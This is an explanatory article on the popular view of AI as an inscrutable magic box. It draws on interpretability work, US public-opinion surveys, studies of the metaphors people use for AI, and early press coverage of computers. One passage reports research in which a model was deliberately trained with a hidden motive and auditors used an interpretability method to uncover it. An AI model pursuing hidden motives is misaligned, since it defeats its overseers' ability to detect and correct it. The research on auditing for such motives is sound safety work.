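# The public view of AI as a magic box, and attempts to explain what AI can and cannot do

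## What the magic-box view is and why experts want to correct it

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer programs that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face, playing a board game or writing a letter. Most people now meet it as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers typed questions in ordinary sentences. Users see only the question and the answer, and have to guess at the rest. One common guess, the *magic-box view*, is that AI can solve any problem by a process that nobody can understand.

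The magic-box view combines the claim that AI can do anything with the claim that nobody can know how it does it. People can hold either without the other. An engineer may expect AI to do every job within a few years and also expect researchers to work out how it works. A sceptic may distrust these programs because they think nobody understands them.

The claims also differ in how well the evidence supports them. The claim that AI can do anything is false of every system in use, although the list of things AI cannot do has been getting shorter. Some limits don't depend on how good the program is. For example, no program can recover a fact from a photograph if the fact left no trace in it. The claim that nobody can know how AI works is partly right, which makes the magic-box view harder to correct than a plain mistake.

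Researchers who study how people use technology would call this view a *folk theory*, an informal explanation of how a technology works that guides how people use it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an oracle will probably check fewer of its answers than someone who thinks of it as a careless assistant. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the person who holds it. Researchers and policymakers also have folk theories, often alongside good technical knowledge.

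### Two meanings of "black box"

Engineers call a system a *black box* when they can see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. The term covers two different situations. A bank customer may not know how the bank computes a credit score, but the analyst who wrote the formula does, and the bank could explain the score by publishing the formula. With other systems, even the makers cannot fully explain the outputs, so they have no full explanation to publish.

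Today's chatbots are, in part, black boxes to their makers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He explains that ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do, as when a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver. Making a chatbot, he says, is more like growing a plant. Its makers choose the overall design, the data and the training procedure, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but nobody designs the detailed structure that results. Anyone who looks inside finds billions of unlabeled numbers.

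The head of an AI company may benefit from an air of mystery, so it matters that others agree with him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the behaviour of such systems as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

For this reason, the popular reply that AI is "only maths" is true but does not settle much. Every step inside a chatbot is arithmetic, so a clerk with enough centuries could work out the chatbot's answer on paper, and still have no idea why it was that answer and not another. *Understanding LLMs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, rejects "it's just statistics" on similar grounds, arguing that parts of the program form small working circuits during training and that an explanation has to describe them.

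Researchers have started to find *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the idea of hedging. Amodei reports that his company identified more than 30 million of them in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can sometimes follow a chain of features to an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin".

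Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that turns a model's internal numbers into English sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training favours descriptions that allow a close match. The descriptions can be wrong, and some mention details that never appeared in the conversation. Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor using the method found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without it. Teachers should therefore say that developers know how they built a model and can trace some of its answers, but cannot explain most of them.

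### How a chatbot produces an answer

The general procedure, however, is public knowledge. A chatbot's core is a *large language model*, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. Lin describes the procedure roughly as follows.

To train a language model on text, developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. The software adjusts the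 model's internal numbers, called *weights*, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text. The weights come to encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France because this improves the predictions, without anyone entering the fact by hand.

*Training on instructions and feedback.* At this stage a model continues text, so if it is given a question, it may well produce five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it again on examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect people's judgements of which answers are better, and use these to train the model to give more answers like them. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a filter that can be removed to leave a neutral model. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and conversations with users do not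 change them.

A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time. The model receives the user's question, along with instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually a likely one but often with an element of chance. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. No step in this loop looks up facts. A wrong date that fits the sentence can come out as smoothly as the right one, and the result is a *fabrication* (many people say "hallucination"), a false statement or invented source that a chatbot presents as fact.

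Companies now surround the model with other software. When the model writes a request for a web search or a calculation, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Apparent memory of earlier conversations usually comes from notes stored outside the model, which the software also adds to the text. Tools can change performance a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model predicts tokens the same way with or without tools, so the question "what can AI do?" has no definite answer unless one specifies the product and its tools.

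### Magic, and who gains from it

The best-known sentence on this subject comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, this "third law" first appeared in a letter in the journal *Science* on 19 January 1968, and later in the 1973 revision of his book *Profiles of the Future*. The text in *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014) confirms that the letter was about UFOs. A flying saucer would look like magic to people on the ground, though its builders would presumably know how it flew.

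The sociologist Max Weber made a similar assumption about modern life as a whole. He called the modern world disenchanted because people believe that one can "in principle, master all things by calculation". A tram passenger does not need to know how the tram works, as long as somebody does. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue that deep learning, the family of techniques behind today's AI, does not fit this view, because it works entirely by calculation and yet experts describe it in the language of magic. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "still a kind of magic" in a 2018 interview.

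Campolo and Crawford use the term *enchanted determinism* for talk that presents AI as both beyond explanation and reliably accurate. Ordinary hype covers up a product's failures, but they say enchanted determinism has its effect when a system succeeds. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and its talents "rather mysterious". Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale beyond human play. This is the "only maths" reply again, and it doesn't help a Go player understand the move.

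Campolo and Crawford's argument is stronger where AI is used to judge people. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a program could tell sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site, correctly for 81% of men and 71% of women. Human judges were correct for 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski could not say with any confidence what the program was detecting, but they concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figure took the place of an explanation and drew attention away from choices people had made, such as using only white faces and allowing only two orientations.

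They argue that the companies and researchers who build these systems benefit from the magic-box view. If a program seems too accurate to ignore but is too mysterious to question, its makers get credit for its successes and can answer complaints by saying they could not have known. People whom the program assesses for bail or credit do not know where to object. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) takes up the argument and describes claims that AI is magic as a strategy for avoiding legal and moral responsibility. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) extends the argument to vocabulary, citing a Georgetown University centre that stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" in 2022 because it misled the public.

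These interpretations of texts and cases do not measure whether magical talk makes customers or courts more lenient, and at least one tribunal was not lenient. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a chatbot gave a passenger false information. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for its own statements and held the airline liable.

### Why correct it, and why that may not work

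The most practical reason to correct the magic-box view is to make AI use safer. Researchers call it *over-reliance* when people accept AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* when they reject, or never seek, output that is right. The magic-box view leads most obviously to over-reliance, but a person who finds the box uncanny may refuse good help, which also does harm. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself beat the conventional group by 16 points. The doctors with access to GPT-4 mostly missed out on its better answers, but these scores cannot show whether they distrusted the model or questioned it poorly.

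Buyers need protection as well. The researchers M. C. Elish and danah boyd, whom Campolo and Crawford quote, found that businesses promote AI with rhetoric that goes "far past the current methodological capabilities". A thousand cases with known answers are enough to test a black box without opening it, but a customer who believes that AI can do anything has little reason to ask for the test.

A third argument is political, because voters and legislators have to decide where AI may be used. Campolo and Crawford fear that talk of superhuman accuracy keeps those decisions from being debated. Lin worries that people who see AI as a mere parrot underestimate its risks, that people who see it as a mind start arguing about its rights, and that both neglect more mundane matters that people control, such as the choice of training data.

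Experts also worry about the field's credibility. In 1961 the AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually be able to do any task people do. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compared researchers like him to alchemists, charging that they had promised far more than their few early results supported. Hubert later wrote that an early success can justify almost any amount of further research. More than fifty years later Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called his own field "alchemy" because nobody could say why certain models worked.

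None of this shows that explaining AI to people does any good. Mishra and Henriksen (2026), in *The Mirror and the Black Box*, call AI literacy "necessary but insufficient". People find it hard to fake fluent, helpful talk on a difficult subject, so listeners have learned to treat it as a sign of competence. A chatbot produces such talk easily. Mishra and Henriksen compare the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. They offer no experiment to support this analogy, but a sequel to the doctors' trial gives it some support. Using the same cases, researchers had a doctor and an AI assess each case separately, then had the AI write a synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin credits the change in procedure, and the doctors did not need to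 understand language models better to benefit from it.

Explaining AI may also put people off tools that would help them, because some of its appeal may come from the wonder that an explanation removes. Mishra and Henriksen suggest that a teacher might introduce AI as "autocomplete on adrenaline" rather than "a brilliant tutor". Yet Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions, and a pupil who takes the teacher's phrase literally could reasonably conclude that AI is useless for mathematics.

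What people learn about AI may soon be out of date. In February 2026, heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* said the international report had found that AI systems still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects. The international report's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, noted that fabrications had become less common. Someone who learned in 2022 that chatbots cannot look things up was right then but would be wrong about most of the products on sale today. Explanations of tokens and training have aged much better than any list of failures, but they are much less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

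## What Americans say AI is and how it works

Most Americans misunderstand how a chatbot produces an answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. Of these, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the textbook answer, that the program guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's website, reports these figures from the pollsters' public dataset.

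The results show that people who have to pick an explanation mostly pick an ordinary one. They do not measure the magic-box view directly, because none of the four answers describes a process that nobody can understand. Random guessing would put about 25% on each answer, and the database answer drew almost twice that, so the choices were not random. However, the four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the pollsters offered no "don't know" option. About 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot, and some of them probably had no view until they saw the list.

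People did much better when pollsters asked what chatbots do. Most (86%) said that they write and answer questions with text, and only about 5% each said that they mainly play video games or control robots. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% said that it read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older people tended to say that programmers wrote rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to say that AI read text.

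Thinking of a chatbot as a database makes it seem less mysterious than it is, and leads people to expect both too much and too little of it. They will expect mistakes to be rare and to come from a bad entry that somebody could find and correct, but a chatbot can fabricate a date that appears in no record and give a different one the next time. They will also expect a chatbot to hold only what somebody has put into it, though it can write a passable poem about a customer's own dog. The post on Mishra's website argues that believing chatbots look up answers probably leads people to trust them too much. This is plausible, but the survey did not test whether people with this belief check fewer answers.

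### Users know little more than non-users

In this survey, regular users were about as likely as the whole sample to choose word prediction (27%) or the database (44%). Frequent users were, however, more likely to know that AI learns from text. Use alone teaches little about the mechanism, because a fluent reply looks the same whether the program retrieved it or composed it.

A later and larger survey found a similar pattern. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University began asking 5,154 adults to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that respondents got 48% right on average, and daily users 49%. Random guessing would average 50%, though respondents may have scored lower simply by saying that they weren't sure. Yet 82% of daily users said that they understand the basics of how AI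 works, compared with 59% of all adults.

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, said that using AI appears to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. The comparison does not establish this, since people who already feel confident may be more likely to take up AI. Whether knowledge changes people's willingness to use AI is a separate question that needs experiments. The Rutgers sample also came from an online panel of volunteers. The researchers used quotas and weighting to match the population, but these cannot remove every difference between volunteers and everyone else.

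### Knowing the word "hallucination" and knowing the fact

Searchlight and Tavern also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew it means making things up. Another 21% took the word literally and thought the AI creates images in its mind, while 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but that gap could easily be chance, since the margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

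The question behind the post on Mishra's website tested vocabulary, so it does not support the post's conclusion that half the public does not know AI can make things up. A person can know that chatbots invent things without knowing what experts call it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, used plainer wording in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. In that survey, 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating".

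Some of that agreement may be politeness, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads or shows to them. Eom and colleagues included three false statements, which help check for this. Of the respondents, 51% disagreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, 49% disagreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 68% disagreed that AI connected to the internet never makes things up. So knowledge is more uneven than the 74% suggests, but few people believed the false statements. The one about well-written prompts drew the most agreement, at 18%, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

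Respondents were also cautious about what AI can do. Only 26% agreed that generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) can distinguish true from false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. More people (42%) agreed that it can only do what humans tell it to do. That belief is hard to reconcile with the magic-box view, but it may also be mistaken, since developers do not specify what these systems will say.

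### What comes to mind first

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports what 5,119 adults said in February 2026 when asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. People answered in their own words, since a list of answers can suggest ideas, and staff sorted the replies into categories. Chatbots came first with 29%, counting both the general word and brand names. Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, made up 8%, images and videos 7%, generative AI or language models 6%, and search engines 3%. The categories large enough for the centre to show add up to only 61%, so many people thought of something less common or gave no usable reply.

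Pew's question asked for a technology, so the absence of magic from the list means little. The 8% for robots is more informative, because it suggests that films no longer supply most people's first association with AI. Films may still shape what some people expect. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes research at the University of Texas at Austin on people who think that entertainment depicts AI realistically. They were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as surveillance tools or rivals for jobs.

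KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News story from June 2026, gives further results from the same Pew survey. About half of adults (49%) had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one daily. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42%, ahead of work tasks at 38%. More adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years (40%) than to help it (16%), and 63% said it was advancing too fast.

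People who are gloomy about AI may still see it as a magic box, since they may fear it precisely because they think it can do anything. Questions about ability test that view more directly. In a YouGov poll that Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026) summarises, 44% of Americans said AI was better than people at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said AI was better and 28% said it was worse. For creativity, the figures were 25% and 37%. Many Americans therefore distinguish between tasks, and they rate AI highest on factual questions, the task best suited to a database.

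Surveys in other countries have asked more about people's awareness of AI and attitudes toward it than about how they think it works. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK adults for a March 2025 report. Communications of the ACM reports that 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Stanford HAI (2026), which compiled surveys from more than 30 countries, found that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Expectations are lower in North America and Europe than in Southeast Asia. These figures don't show whether people elsewhere are as likely as Americans to picture AI as a database.

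The British work raises an objection to quizzing the public at all. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote it, criticises what she calls a "deficit model", in which AI researchers attribute public distrust to ignorance. She argues that people can judge what AI might do to society without knowing its technical details. Her argument seems right for questions such as whether an algorithm should decide parole. It is less convincing when someone is deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer, because a wrong idea of how the chatbot works can do direct harm.

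### Genies, tools and search engines

The most detailed evidence on how people picture AI comes from metaphors. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month what the best metaphor for how AI works is, and why. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, with some months missing because of technical problems. The instructions stressed that accuracy mattered less than "understanding how you are thinking". To keep out answers written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 replies that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790.

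Software then turned each reply into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that replies with similar meanings have similar lists. A clustering program sorted about 80% of the replies into 50 groups. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them into 20. For instance, they put a chef who combines ingredients and someone stringing ideas together under "synthesizer". They added a leftover reply to a group if it was close enough to the group's average. About a tenth of the replies remained ungrouped.

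| Image | Replies | Share | What it covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% | Calculator, engine, hammer, Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% | A mind that reasons, often without emotion |
| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% | Google, or something that navigates a database |
| Library | 610 | 5% | Encyclopedia, or a librarian who knows every book |
| Genie | 498 | 4% | Also wizards and fortune tellers |
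| God | 141 | 1% | An all-knowing presence |
| Folklore figure | 78 | 1% | Fairy godmother, ghost, angel, devil |

Genies, gods and folklore figures make up 717 replies, or about 6%. Search engines and libraries, the images closest to a database, make up 1,639, or about 14%, so people volunteered images of looking things up more than twice as often as openly magical ones. The gap between this 14% and Searchlight's 45% is probably due largely to the form of the question. Someone who would have volunteered "a calculator" may still choose the database from a list of four options. No pollster offered "it works like magic" as a fifth option, so we don't know how many people would have chosen it.

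Counting genie comparisons may also miss people who expect AI to know everything but describe it in everyday terms. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", and another to an encyclopedia of all the information in the universe. Neither comparison counts as magical in the table. Some participants who compared AI to a genie, however, showed little reverence for it. One chose the image because a genie can create both good and bad things.

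### Warmer and more human, but less competent

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, a language model estimated how well "he" or "she" would fit in the place of "AI", compared with "it":

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

In "AI is a teacher", for example, "he" or "she" fits better than "it", so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. To score warmth, the researchers took words that earlier research had rated as warm or cold, and subtracted the average list of numbers for the cold words from the average list for the warm ones. This gives a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score, between −1 and 1, measures how closely its own list matches that direction. They scored competence the same way.

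Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. Cheng and colleagues found that comparisons to gods also became more common, though from a very low level, while those to genies and folklore figures showed no reliable trend. People seem to have moved towards thinking of AI as a helpful person rather than a supernatural being.

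Some of these scores look wrong. Among the researchers' own examples, "It grinds my gears" is scored as warm, and so is a reply saying that AI is a computer predicting the next word with no understanding. Averaging over a thousand replies reduces the effect of many such errors, but not of those that grow or shrink as people's vocabulary changes. The percentages can also mislead, because a very small change in warmth can be a large percentage increase. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase.

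Magical images have some connection with trust. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more and were more willing to use it, even after controlling for age, gender, ethnicity and existing AI use. Those who called it a thief trusted it less. But the full statistical model explained only 21% of the variation in trust, and because the researchers asked each person only once, they could not tell whether the image led to the trust or the other way around. Genies are harder to interpret. Women and non-binary people chose them more often than men did but trusted AI less, while non-white participants chose them more often than white participants did and trusted AI more.

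### A wrong answer that is becoming partly right

All these studies date quickly because the products keep changing. Searchlight's word-prediction answer describes what the language model does, but many chatbots now also search the web, so a person who has watched one list its web pages has good reason to say that it looks things up. Search engines have changed too. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes an earlier survey in which 65% of adults at least sometimes saw AI-written summaries above their search results. By December 2026 the figure was 77%, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

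Pollsters now have to treat chatbots and search engines as one product. When Ipsos (2026) asked users of Google's chatbot Gemini how they had reached it, 39% said they had gone to its website or app and typed a question. Another answer option was that they had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of ordinary Google results. Someone who sees Gemini only in those summaries is using a search engine, so it is reasonable for them to describe Gemini as one.

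Searchlight's question on how AI learns has had a similar flaw from the start, because it allows only one answer and a partly correct answer counts as wrong. The 23% who said that people typed in answers to millions of questions were wrong about the first and largest stage of training, but partly right about the later training on examples of good responses.

The word "exact" in the database answer is still false, because even a chatbot that searches can misreport the page it has just found or add a detail that was never there. Lawyers who mistook a chatbot for a search engine found out about such errors in court. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

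Survey questions about AI's consequences should therefore stay valid longer than questions about how it works. The statement that AI connected to the internet never makes things up was false in 2025 and is still false, whichever tools a chatbot has. But rewriting old questions means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The first Rutgers survey, in late 2024, used eight statements, and Schumann reported for the university that 23% of people got at least five right. The 2026 survey used 12, so we can't tell from its average of 48% whether Americans have learned anything since.

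## Electronic brains and obedient machines: computers in the press from the 1940s to the 1980s

Reporters were calling computers brains more than 70 years before ChatGPT was released. In February 1946 the US Army presented ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had designed to work out the paths of artillery shells. The *New York World-Telegram* headlined its story "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology". The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* told readers that the machine thought faster than Einstein, and the *Boston Post* captioned a picture "No problem too tough for Robot".

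Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, reprints these headlines and describes what the reporters saw. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. People with desk calculators would have needed three days.

The demonstration showed ENIAC's real speed but left out the preparation. A group of women set the machine up for each problem, partly by arranging cables and switches. A complex problem took weeks to enter and correct, according to *ENIAC 75* (2021), a blog post that reprints the Associated Press story of the time. Anyone who saw only the button pressed and the answer appear could easily credit the machine with its operators' thinking. Although the Associated Press called ENIAC a "30-ton monster", it did better than most by also explaining that the machine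 combined the abacus with electronics.

The inventors tried to correct the impression from the first day. John Mauchly, who designed ENIAC with Presper Eckert, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine did not replace original thinking. When a school pupil wrote to ask about algebra, he replied that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that a person must first decide which arithmetic to do. In Britain, *The Times* printed a letter from the physicist Douglas Hartree objecting to its headline "An Electronic Brain". Martin found that such objections had little effect on later headlines.

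But scientists and officials were using the same word. Also in November 1946, a British government department announced a planned computer, the ACE, as "a New Automatic Brain". Three days later, Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the biologist, said in a BBC talk that he hoped the ACE would "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines (quoted in Jones, 2016, *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*). As an example, he said it could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not.

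Writers who explained how the machines worked could still make large claims about them. *We Have Never Been Digital*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think* (1949) as the first book on electronic computers for a general audience. Berkeley described the relays and vacuum tubes of particular machines in detail. He also predicted self-driving lawnmowers, automatic translation and machines that take dictation, and asked what he would do when a robot made his skills worthless. The machines he described were obsolete within a few years, but many of his predictions eventually came true.

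Businesspeople had their own reasons to make big promises about computers. In 1953 W. B. Worthington, an office systems specialist who soon left his job to become a computer consultant, warned that the first firm in each industry to use a computer would "run rings around" its competition. No American company had yet used one for administrative work. When companies did, the results nearly always disappointed them, because the machines needed more staff and took longer to get running than expected.

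### The perceptron

Inventors sometimes described machines that did not exist yet. In February 1948 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter told BBC listeners about a mechanical tortoise that would moan in the cold, hide from loud noises and come out from under the sofa to sit by the fire. Jones points out that Walter had not begun to build it. The tortoises he built soon afterwards steered towards lights and backed away from obstacles. This was impressive for such simple devices, but much less than he had promised.

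The most famous case is the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. On 7 July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the work, invited reporters to a demonstration in Washington. They saw a simulation rather than a physical perceptron. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* explains that Rosenblatt ran it on an IBM 704, a five-ton general-purpose computer at the Weather Bureau.

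The program had to tell punched cards with squares marked on the left from cards with squares marked on the right, though nobody had written a rule for doing so. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the computer made no distinction between them for the first 50 trials, and then began to print one letter for left and another for right.

The simplest textbook version of a perceptron shows how this can happen. The program gives each position on the card a weight, and adds up the weights of the positions that carry a mark:

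total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here w is the weight of a position, and x is 1 if the position has a mark and 0 if not. The program outputs "left" if the total is above zero and "right" otherwise. After a wrong answer, it adds 1 to the weights of the marked positions if the correct answer was "left", and subtracts 1 if it was "right".

Suppose a card has only two positions, and the weight for each starts at zero. A card with a mark on the left gives a total of 0, so the program wrongly answers "right" and raises the left weight to 1. From then on it answers correctly for both cards. Rosenblatt's program first passed the marks through a layer of randomly connected units, but it too learned by changing weights, without needing any concept of "left".

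The *Times* opened its story by reporting that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly, and that the first one would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000.

Some of this came from Rosenblatt himself. Further down, the story reported him saying that the machine would be the first to think as the human brain does, and that it would be possible *in principle* to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. The opening sentence presented that possibility as something the Navy expected. Rosenblatt also told reporters that he could explain why the machine learned, but only in highly technical terms, so readers got the prediction without an explanation of how the machine worked. Smithsonian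 magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes another *Times* story, published five days later under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

Rosenblatt's team went on to build a perceptron, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a post on a personal blog, it told squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy and learned to distinguish the letters X and E after 20 examples. These results were an advance on the punched cards, but telling two letters apart is still far from reading.

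Much of the *Times*'s 1958 forecast has since come true. Programs now recognise faces and translate speech, and they learn by adjusting weights, as Rosenblatt's did. This took more than half a century and vastly larger networks, so readers who believed the forecast were wrong for decades. Anyone who concluded from the punched cards that such a machine could never learn to translate was also wrong.

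### A machine that does only what it is told

Experts who disliked hearing computers called brains usually answered that a computer does only what someone has told it to do. Ada Lovelace had made the same argument in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it has no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

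In December 1946 Hartree told BBC listeners that the new machines had "a limited amount of judgement", because they could choose between actions, but that a person had to work out every possible course in advance. In 1951 he said that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". The physicist Donald MacKay tried to make the same point by explaining binary numbers and computer storage, apparently hoping listeners would see how elementary computers were. Jones objects that nobody knew how brains worked, so describing a computer's simple operations could not show that it was unable to think.

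The mathematician Alan Turing answered Hartree on the BBC a few days later. He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but said that people need not know the consequences of their orders. A programmer can write every rule of a search through millions of possibilities without knowing what it will find. The zoologist John Zachary Young made a related point about animals in his BBC lectures of 1950. Although he was an anatomist and believed in taking things apart, he denied that knowing the smallest parts gives full knowledge of the whole, because so much depends on how they are organised.

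IBM is often said to have spread the slogan to calm customers who were afraid of thinking machines, but this is unproven. IBM cannot have started it, since Hartree was using the argument six years before the company announced its first commercial electronic computer, the 701, in 1952. It may have helped to spread it. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine is not a genie and does not work by magic, although his own checkers program had learned to play better than he did. But one researcher's article is much weaker evidence than a sales manual or an internal memo would be.

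IBM's advertisements sometimes made bold claims, too. *Romancing the Machine* (Joerges, 1989) summarises a study by William Aspray and Donald Beaver of how firms marketed computers. In the late 1960s, IBM and others presented computers as a solution to traffic, pollution, crime and unemployment among minorities. Later advertisements promised "answers to any question you need to ask". A company could easily have told nervous managers that the computer was obedient while telling everyone that it would solve their problems.

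By the 1970s some AI researchers thought that the correction had become a problem. Raphael (1977), in *The Thinking Computer*, called it "the stupid computer myth" and traced it to Lovelace, without mentioning IBM. He accepted that a computer always follows its program, but complained that people drew the wrong conclusion from this, because a program can tell a computer how to learn. He compared the effect to giving someone a jigsaw puzzle and remarking that the pieces don't fit together, after which few people would try very hard to solve it.

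Raphael also attacked the idea that computers are just fast arithmetic machines. He wrote that a typical computer's manual listed perhaps 10 or 20 operations that resemble arithmetic and 100 or 200 that do not, such as moving, comparing and matching symbols. This is a good answer to that idea, but it does less to show that computers can be intelligent, since moving a symbol takes no more intelligence than adding two numbers.

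The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a better reason in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He explained that the earliest programs were lists of commands, and their programmers had to imagine what would happen at every moment. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s, instead used rules of the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of this kind, try this method". The program applied a rule whenever it fitted, so it could reach solutions that its programmers had not foreseen.

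Minsky thought most people believed computers would never really think, and that most also believed AI had already got much further than it had. He offered no survey for either claim, and both he and Raphael wanted people to take their field seriously. But people can easily hold both beliefs. In the 1961 film comedy *The Honeymoon Machine*, which *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* describes, a scientist says his computer cannot quite think, then credits it with a "superhuman memory". The heroes use the computer to predict roulette.

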